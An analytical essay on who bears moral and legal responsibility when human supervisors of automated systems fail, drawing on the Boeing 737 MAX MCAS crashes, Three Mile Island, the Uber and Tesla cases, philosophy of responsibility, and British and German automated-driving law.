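MCAS had been pushing the nose of Lion Air flight 610 down for several minutes before the captain handed the controls to the first officer, who was flying when the aircraft hit the sea. Neither pilot's manuals or training had mentioned MCAS. Whether the pilots were to blame depends on how far ignorance excuses a person and on who was responsible for their ignorance.

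### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls them the control condition and the epistemic, or knowledge, condition. In its example, John presses a wall button he mistakes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John presses the button freely, but he doesn't know what he is doing to Mary.

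The encyclopedia lists four things that a person may need to be aware of to be blameworthy. The Lion Air captain's decision to hand over the controls without mentioning how much he had been trimming shows how they can come apart:

| Awareness of | What the captain probably knew |
|---|---|
| The action | He was giving his colleague the controls, but not an aircraft that MCAS would keep pushing down |
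| Its moral significance | Lives depended on the flight, but not on whether he mentioned the trimming |
| Its consequences | The nose-down movements might continue, but not why or for how long |
| The alternatives | He had cutout switches, but apparently didn't see that the situation called for them |

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must foresee to be responsible for harm. Some think foreseeing harm of some kind is enough, and a captain surrounded by warnings certainly foresaw that. But he had no reason to think that silence about the trim would cause it.

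Missing information can also take away control. Both pilots could reach the cutout switches, so they were physically able to stop MCAS at any time, but a switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it. Some philosophers go further and treat knowledge as part of control, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*.

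Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn these ideas into a test for supervisors. An effective supervisor needs causal power (an action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation, including which action would work), self-control, and intentions that fit the job. As far as anyone knows, all the MAX crews were fit to fly and wanted to save their aircraft, so they differed mainly in power and knowledge:

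| | Causal power | Epistemic access |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the day before the accident | The switches worked, and the crew could trim by hand | They found the remedy without knowing the cause |
| Lion Air 610 | The switches would have stopped MCAS | They found neither the cause nor the remedy |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | They could stop MCAS but could not undo its trim by hand | They apparently knew the remedy |

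The crew that survived had never heard of MCAS either. Sterz and colleagues allow for this, since they require a supervisor to know only enough to do the job. Pilots don't have to know how every system works to be responsible for the flight, but they need some reliable way to find an action that will save it.

Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions are the conditions of moral responsibility, which gives the formula:

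**effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions**

A company that doesn't give its supervisors the information they need to be effective can't hold them morally responsible when they fail. A manufacturer that relies on pilots as the backup for a sensor must either tell them what they need to know or accept the blame itself.

### Ignorance that a person should have avoided

The formula would excuse too many people if it were applied only to the moment of the accident. A pilot who arrives drunk lacks self-control, and one who slept through the training course lacks knowledge, but nobody would excuse them for that. Most philosophers agree that ignorance doesn't fully excuse people who are to blame for being ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith calls the earlier failure that led to the ignorance a "benighting act". For example, John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet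 unread, or ignored a sign above the button.

One argument, due mainly to Michael Zimmerman, would excuse nearly everyone. Suppose a pilot makes a mistake because he skipped a course. He is to blame for the mistake only if he is to blame for skipping the course, and he is to blame for that only if he knew it was wrong or was to blame for not knowing. The same test applies to that ignorance, and so on, so he is to blame only if he knowingly did wrong at some earlier point, which is probably rare. The argument would also excuse a Boeing engineer who sincerely believed that pilots would cope.

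Few philosophers accept this conclusion. William FitzPatrick's reply is the most useful one for judging professionals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes his view as holding that people are to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it, given their abilities and opportunities, and failed to because of a fault such as laziness or overconfidence. Critics answer that overconfident people see no reason to check, so it isn't reasonable to expect them to. That may be true of some people, but pilots work under rules that require them to check whether or not they feel the need. Investigators can also find out whether a pilot attended a course, though rarely what he was thinking if he missed it.

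By FitzPatrick's standard, the Lion Air pilots were not to blame for their ignorance of MCAS, because they could not have learned about it from their manuals, however carefully they studied. The first officer also had trouble with the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed, but he had been taught those and could have practiced them. Even so, avoidable ignorance counts against a person only to the extent that the knowledge would have helped, and those steps were not designed to stop a moving stabilizer.

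The SAS crew at Gottröra fall between these cases. The manuals described the function that pushed their thrust levers forward, and a very diligent pilot might have found the description. The airline had a much better chance of finding it because it had staff to read manuals and decide what to teach, so it bears more of the blame for the pilots' ignorance.

### Following responsibility back to the designers

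Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, extend the idea of an earlier failure from one person to everyone who designs, builds or uses a machine. They wrote mainly about weapons but intended their account, which has two conditions, to apply to other automated systems too.

Under the **tracking** condition, a system must respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant human reasons for acting. For MCAS, tracking the facts would mean:

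- if the nose were dangerously high, MCAS would register that it was;
- if the nose were not dangerously high, MCAS would not register that it was.

The original MCAS failed the second test when a sensor was faulty. It also responded poorly to the pilots' reasons. A crew that trims the nose up twenty times clearly has a reason to do so, yet MCAS activated again five seconds after each correction. The redesigned version does much better on both counts.

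The **tracing** condition requires that people can trace an outcome back to at least one person who understood the system properly and could fairly answer for it. Van den Hoven had argued earlier that pilots should check, before they start work, that their equipment will let them do their duty. Pilots who skip this check and later find that the equipment prevents them from doing their duty may be responsible for the result. But pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics when they make the check, and if those people have let them down, responsibility passes back to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers have a duty to make the check possible.

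No check before take-off would have revealed MCAS to the crew of the Lion Air 737 MAX, and that was partly deliberate. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes Boeing's rejection of an indicator light for MCAS and a plan to downplay the system. In preliminary findings that Fortune (2020) quoted, the committee complained of a "lack of transparency with both regulators and customers".

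Tracing is less helpful for deciding which individual at Boeing should be held responsible. Some people there knew that MCAS relied on one sensor, some knew that its maximum movement had increased, and others decided what the manuals would contain. Perhaps nobody put all of this together. A company could formally satisfy the condition by naming one engineer as the responsible person, but this would only change who gets blamed unless that engineer had the knowledge and the authority to stop the project.

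### When nobody could have known

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines create situations in which neither the operator nor the designers could have known what the machine would do. Normally, he writes, an operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator, because it sets out what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. For example, a person who burns down the house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

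A machine that keeps learning in use can change in ways that no manual describes and no programmer could predict. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The operator didn't choose this and the manufacturer couldn't have foreseen it, so Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed.

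There was no such responsibility gap in the MAX accidents, because MCAS was not a learning system and Boeing's engineers could have worked out what a false sensor reading would make it do. Matthias's point about manuals is more relevant, and it favors the pilots. Boeing never described MCAS in the manual, so by this reasoning it never transferred control of MCAS to the crew, who had no reason to expect the system to move the stabilizer as it did.

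The gap is probably narrower than Matthias suggests, even for learning systems. A manufacturer may be unable to predict a particular output, but it can still measure how often the system goes wrong and decide whether to sell it. Matthias accepts that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. An airline that installs a neural network knowing that it gives bad advice once in 10,000 flights has accepted that risk on behalf of its passengers, even though nobody could have predicted which flight would be affected. Developers can also stop a system learning before it enters service, so that pilots use the same version that was tested.

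### The moral crumple zone

The opposite danger is that people blame the nearest person too readily. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators could not read the water level in the steam generator directly and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission criticized the control room and the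 management, but also wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

Elish also points to a bias in how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that failed.

The concept explains where blame tends to fall, but it can't show that the blame is undeserved in a given case. Elish acknowledges that the pilots of Air France 447, her other main example, should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Their displays misled them, yet one of them kept pulling back on the stick through nearly a minute of continuous stall warning. One can think that Airbus, the airline and the regulators got off too lightly and still think that the pilot flew badly.

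The MAX pilots were only partly a crumple zone. After the first crash, Boeing stressed that an existing procedure covered the fault, which implied that the crew should have used it. But the public learned about MCAS within weeks, and after the second crash Boeing received most of the blame. The case is closer to Elish's counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time those accidents became widely known, investigators had traced them to the software.

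Traces of the earlier view remain. A US appeals court wrote in 2026 that "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes to MCAS had caused the crashes. This wording emphasizes the pilots over Boeing's changes and omits the faulty sensors. However, the NTSB (2023) complained that Ethiopia's final report on flight 302 paid too little attention to human performance. Investigators need to study what the crew did even when the crew is not to blame, because the next crew may face the same confusion.

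### Does command include the unknown?

Many pilots would reject much of this sympathy. They might reply that a captain is there to handle what nobody foresaw, and that airlines could almost do without one if the manual covered every failure. No pilot understands every system on an airliner, so if ignorance of a system were an excuse, a captain would always have one. Passengers are safer when one person takes responsibility for everything that happens on board. These pilots could also point out that one crew stopped MCAS without knowing what it was.

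Some philosophical work supports this position. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe that people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin have to answer for the result. Alexander Guerrero argues that people who know they may be doing serious harm should hold back, even if their uncertainty is nobody's fault. The captain who flew from Denpasar to Jakarta the day before the accident didn't know about MCAS, but he knew his aircraft had an unexplained fault, and he continued the flight with the stall warning sounding. His ignorance of the cause only partly excuses that decision, although none of his checklists included an instruction to land early.

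The usual reply is that a duty requires the means to fulfil it. The captain still has a duty, however. "Responsible" can mean that a task is yours or that a bad result is your fault, and accepting command makes the captain responsible in the first sense but not necessarily the second. Similarly, a surgeon is responsible for the patient throughout an operation but isn't to blame if the hospital has mislabelled the blood.

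Responsibility also depends on what kind of uncertainty the captain accepted. Pilots agree to face bad weather, failing engines and combinations of faults that nobody has imagined, but not uncertainty that exists because the manufacturer left out facts it knew. If they did, a manufacturer could reduce its own responsibility by telling its customers less.

### Can an explanation shift the blame?

So far, supervisors have tended to be excused when they lacked information. Giving them information can therefore make them easier to blame, whether or not it helped them.

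Suppose the diversion assistant recommends Northfield and displays "CROSSWIND 27, RUNWAY WET". The pilots accept, and the aircraft slides off the runway. The airline can argue that the pilots had the reasons in front of them. If they had refused and run short of fuel on the way to Eastport, it could have argued that the assistant had shown them why Northfield was better. In the SAS case, an American investigator similarly pointed to a manual to argue that the airline had the necessary information, but providing information doesn't ensure that anyone has understood it.

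An explanation should count against a supervisor only if it was correct, a typical member of the profession could have understood it in the time available, and the supervisor could still have done something useful. The developer should have to show with tests that typical members of the profession can understand the explanation in that time, because almost any message looks clear after an accident.

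Sterz and colleagues warn that supervisors who must justify every override in writing may let bad outputs pass. If a pilot has to file a report for rejecting the assistant's advice but not for accepting it, accepting it is safer for the pilot's career.

There is little direct evidence on explanations and blame, but one experiment tested a related kind of help, software that narrows the choice of actions. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible actions, and the software left six, four, two or one of them available. Participants had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. Those with a single option made better and faster decisions, but felt less responsible for a crash than the others. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with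 six.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can safely remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. But their procedure suggests a more worrying conclusion, that supervisors' sense of guilt is poor evidence of whether they had any control. The researchers wanted every participant to experience a failure, so they made every action in the last emergency lead to a crash. Asked straight afterwards, participants who had been offered several actions felt responsible even though none would have worked. A company could exploit this by offering supervisors choices that make no difference, which the researchers call pseudo-choices.

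### What the law expects of pilots and drivers

Aviation law gives the captain both authority and responsibility. Under a US rule that Elish quotes, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. The international rules, in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, make the pilot in command responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not" and give that pilot final authority over the aircraft.

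Elish reports that American courts have consistently treated this authority as determining who is ultimately liable. But the rule's main practical purpose is to establish who makes the decisions. A captain may break other rules in an emergency, and nobody on board can overrule him. The captain is responsible for operating the aircraft but not for its design, and manufacturers have paid large sums for accidents in which a captain was in command.

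Lawmakers have defined responsibility more exactly for cars, probably because they could not assume that a driver who has been told to relax is in command. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person sitting in an authorized car that is driving itself. That person commits no offence through the way the car drives. The immunity ends when the person takes control or when the time allowed by a takeover request runs out. To be authorized, the car must make a request that the user can perceive, allow enough time to prepare and take over, and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

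Since 2017, German law has allowed drivers using an automated driving system to turn their attention from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over. They must resume control without delay when the system prompts them to, or when they recognize, or should recognize from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using it no longer exist.

| | When the person must act | What the system must provide |
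|---|---|---|
| Pilot in command | Throughout the flight | Clear and timely information and alerts, under general design rules |
| British user-in-charge | When a takeover request requires it | A perceptible request with enough time to respond |
| German driver | On request, or when the need is obvious | A perceptible request with enough time to respond, but no message where the need is obvious |

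The two driving laws closely match the philosophers' distinction. In Britain, a driver who gets no request can't be guilty of failing to respond to it. The German rule also covers ignorance that the driver should have avoided. That rule seems fair when a driver keeps reading while smoke comes from the bonnet. It is harder to apply to less dramatic events, because a driver who is legally allowed to read email will miss things that are obvious to anyone watching the road.

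Under both laws, a great deal depends on a message that needn't include a reason. A British driver whose time to take over has run out is legally in charge, even if he can't yet tell whether the problem is a failed camera or a lorry on its side. A court could take that into account in deciding whether he then drove carelessly, but it would be better for the car to tell him what the problem is. The Act is stronger on what companies tell the government. A company commits an offence if it withholds safety information from the authorities or gives them false safety information, and a more serious offence if this leads to a death.

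### What happened to Boeing

American prosecutors never asked a jury whether Boeing was to blame for the MAX crashes. According to the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Justice Department charged the company in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees intentionally misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility, and the department agreed to defer the prosecution. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper compliance program. A year later the department agreed not to prosecute, under a new agreement that required Boeing to provide about $1.1 billion, including a fine, money for the victims' families and funding for its own safety programs.

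The Justice Department said that a trial might end without further punishment for Boeing (Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor called this argument "unserious" because the government already had a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive (The Texas Lawbook). He also agreed with the families that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (FlightGlobal). But he found that he had no power to refuse and dismissed the case in November 2025. The appeals court rejected the families' petitions in March 2026, and in April they asked the full court to review that decision (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*).

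The charge was deceiving a regulator, not leaving pilots uninformed. The two are connected because the FAA relied partly on what Boeing told it when deciding what training pilots needed. The trial court accepted a link to the deaths when it held that the passengers were "crime victims", a legal term for people directly and proximately harmed by a crime.

Prosecutors brought only one individual to trial, Mark Forkner, formerly Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. They accused him of deceiving the FAA about MCAS. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022. The verdict shows how hard it is to trace a company's failure to one employee, but it doesn't show that nobody at Boeing was at fault.

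Civil courts have gone further in compensating families. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for compensatory damages in the Ethiopian cases, so legal responsibility did not fall on the pilots, and juries had only to decide the amount. Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports that an Illinois jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer in 2026. Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial* reports that this was the third such trial scheduled over flight 302.

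### What happened to the safety drivers

After a fatal crash in Arizona, the safety driver of a self-driving test car fared worse than Uber, her employer. In March 2018 the car was driving itself when it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down. Elish notes that the software had misidentified Herzberg and that Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, yet within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault.

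In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A prosecutor in another county charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez's ignorance was more avoidable than the MAX pilots'. Her job was to watch the road, and she could have seen Herzberg by looking up. But the NTSB also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The car detected something in the road more than five seconds before the crash but gave no useful warning. An alert at that point might have saved Herzberg's life, and only Uber could have provided one.

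A Florida jury divided the blame in a 2019 crash that involved Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it when the car ran through a junction and killed a young woman. In August 2025 the jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, with total compensatory damages of $129 million:

**0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million from Tesla**

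The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Civil courts can divide responsibility like this, but criminal courts mostly can't, which partly explains why Vasquez's conviction seems so lopsided. Although her guilt didn't make Uber innocent, she was the only one convicted.

### Why records matter

Judging who is responsible requires evidence of what the machine did and what the person could have known. On Lion Air 610, investigators could tell MCAS's commands from the pilots' because the flight recorder stored automatic and manual trim commands separately. If it had stored only the stabilizer's position, the pilots might have seemed to be correcting their own mistakes.

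Machine-learning systems need fuller records, since nobody can reconstruct their behavior from a written set of rules. Two of EASA's objectives deal with this. Under EXP-08, the developer should ensure that the system records the results of its own monitoring, such as a warning that conditions are outside its operational design domain. Under EXP-09, the developer should provide the means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain afterwards how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. For the diversion assistant, a useful record would include:

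| What the system records | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Weather reports and fuel figures received | Whether the assistant was working from true facts |
| Software version, recommendation and confidence | Whether it behaved as it had in tests |
| Results of its monitoring | Whether it detected that it was outside its limits |
| Exact wording on the display, with times | What the pilots could have known, and how long they had |
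| Pilots' questions and commands | What they did with the information |

It is easy to overlook the need to record what the display showed. On Air France 447, the recorder didn't store the airspeed shown to the pilot who was flying, so BEA could only estimate how long it was wrong. An explanation that software composes during the flight would also be lost unless the system saved it, and running the software again later might produce different wording.

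German law requires cars to record the time and place whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the car asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. This record protects both drivers and manufacturers because either can use it to prove whether the car asked the driver to take over.

However, records can make the operator's decisions more visible than the designers'. A log of the final minutes might show that an explanation appeared at 14:02:10 and that the captain accepted the recommendation four seconds later. It would not show the meetings, years earlier, in which people chose the wording, set the confidence threshold or left a system out of the manual. For the MAX, the flight recorders showed what the pilots did with the trim switches, but the decision to let MCAS move the stabilizer about four times as far was in Boeing's engineering files.
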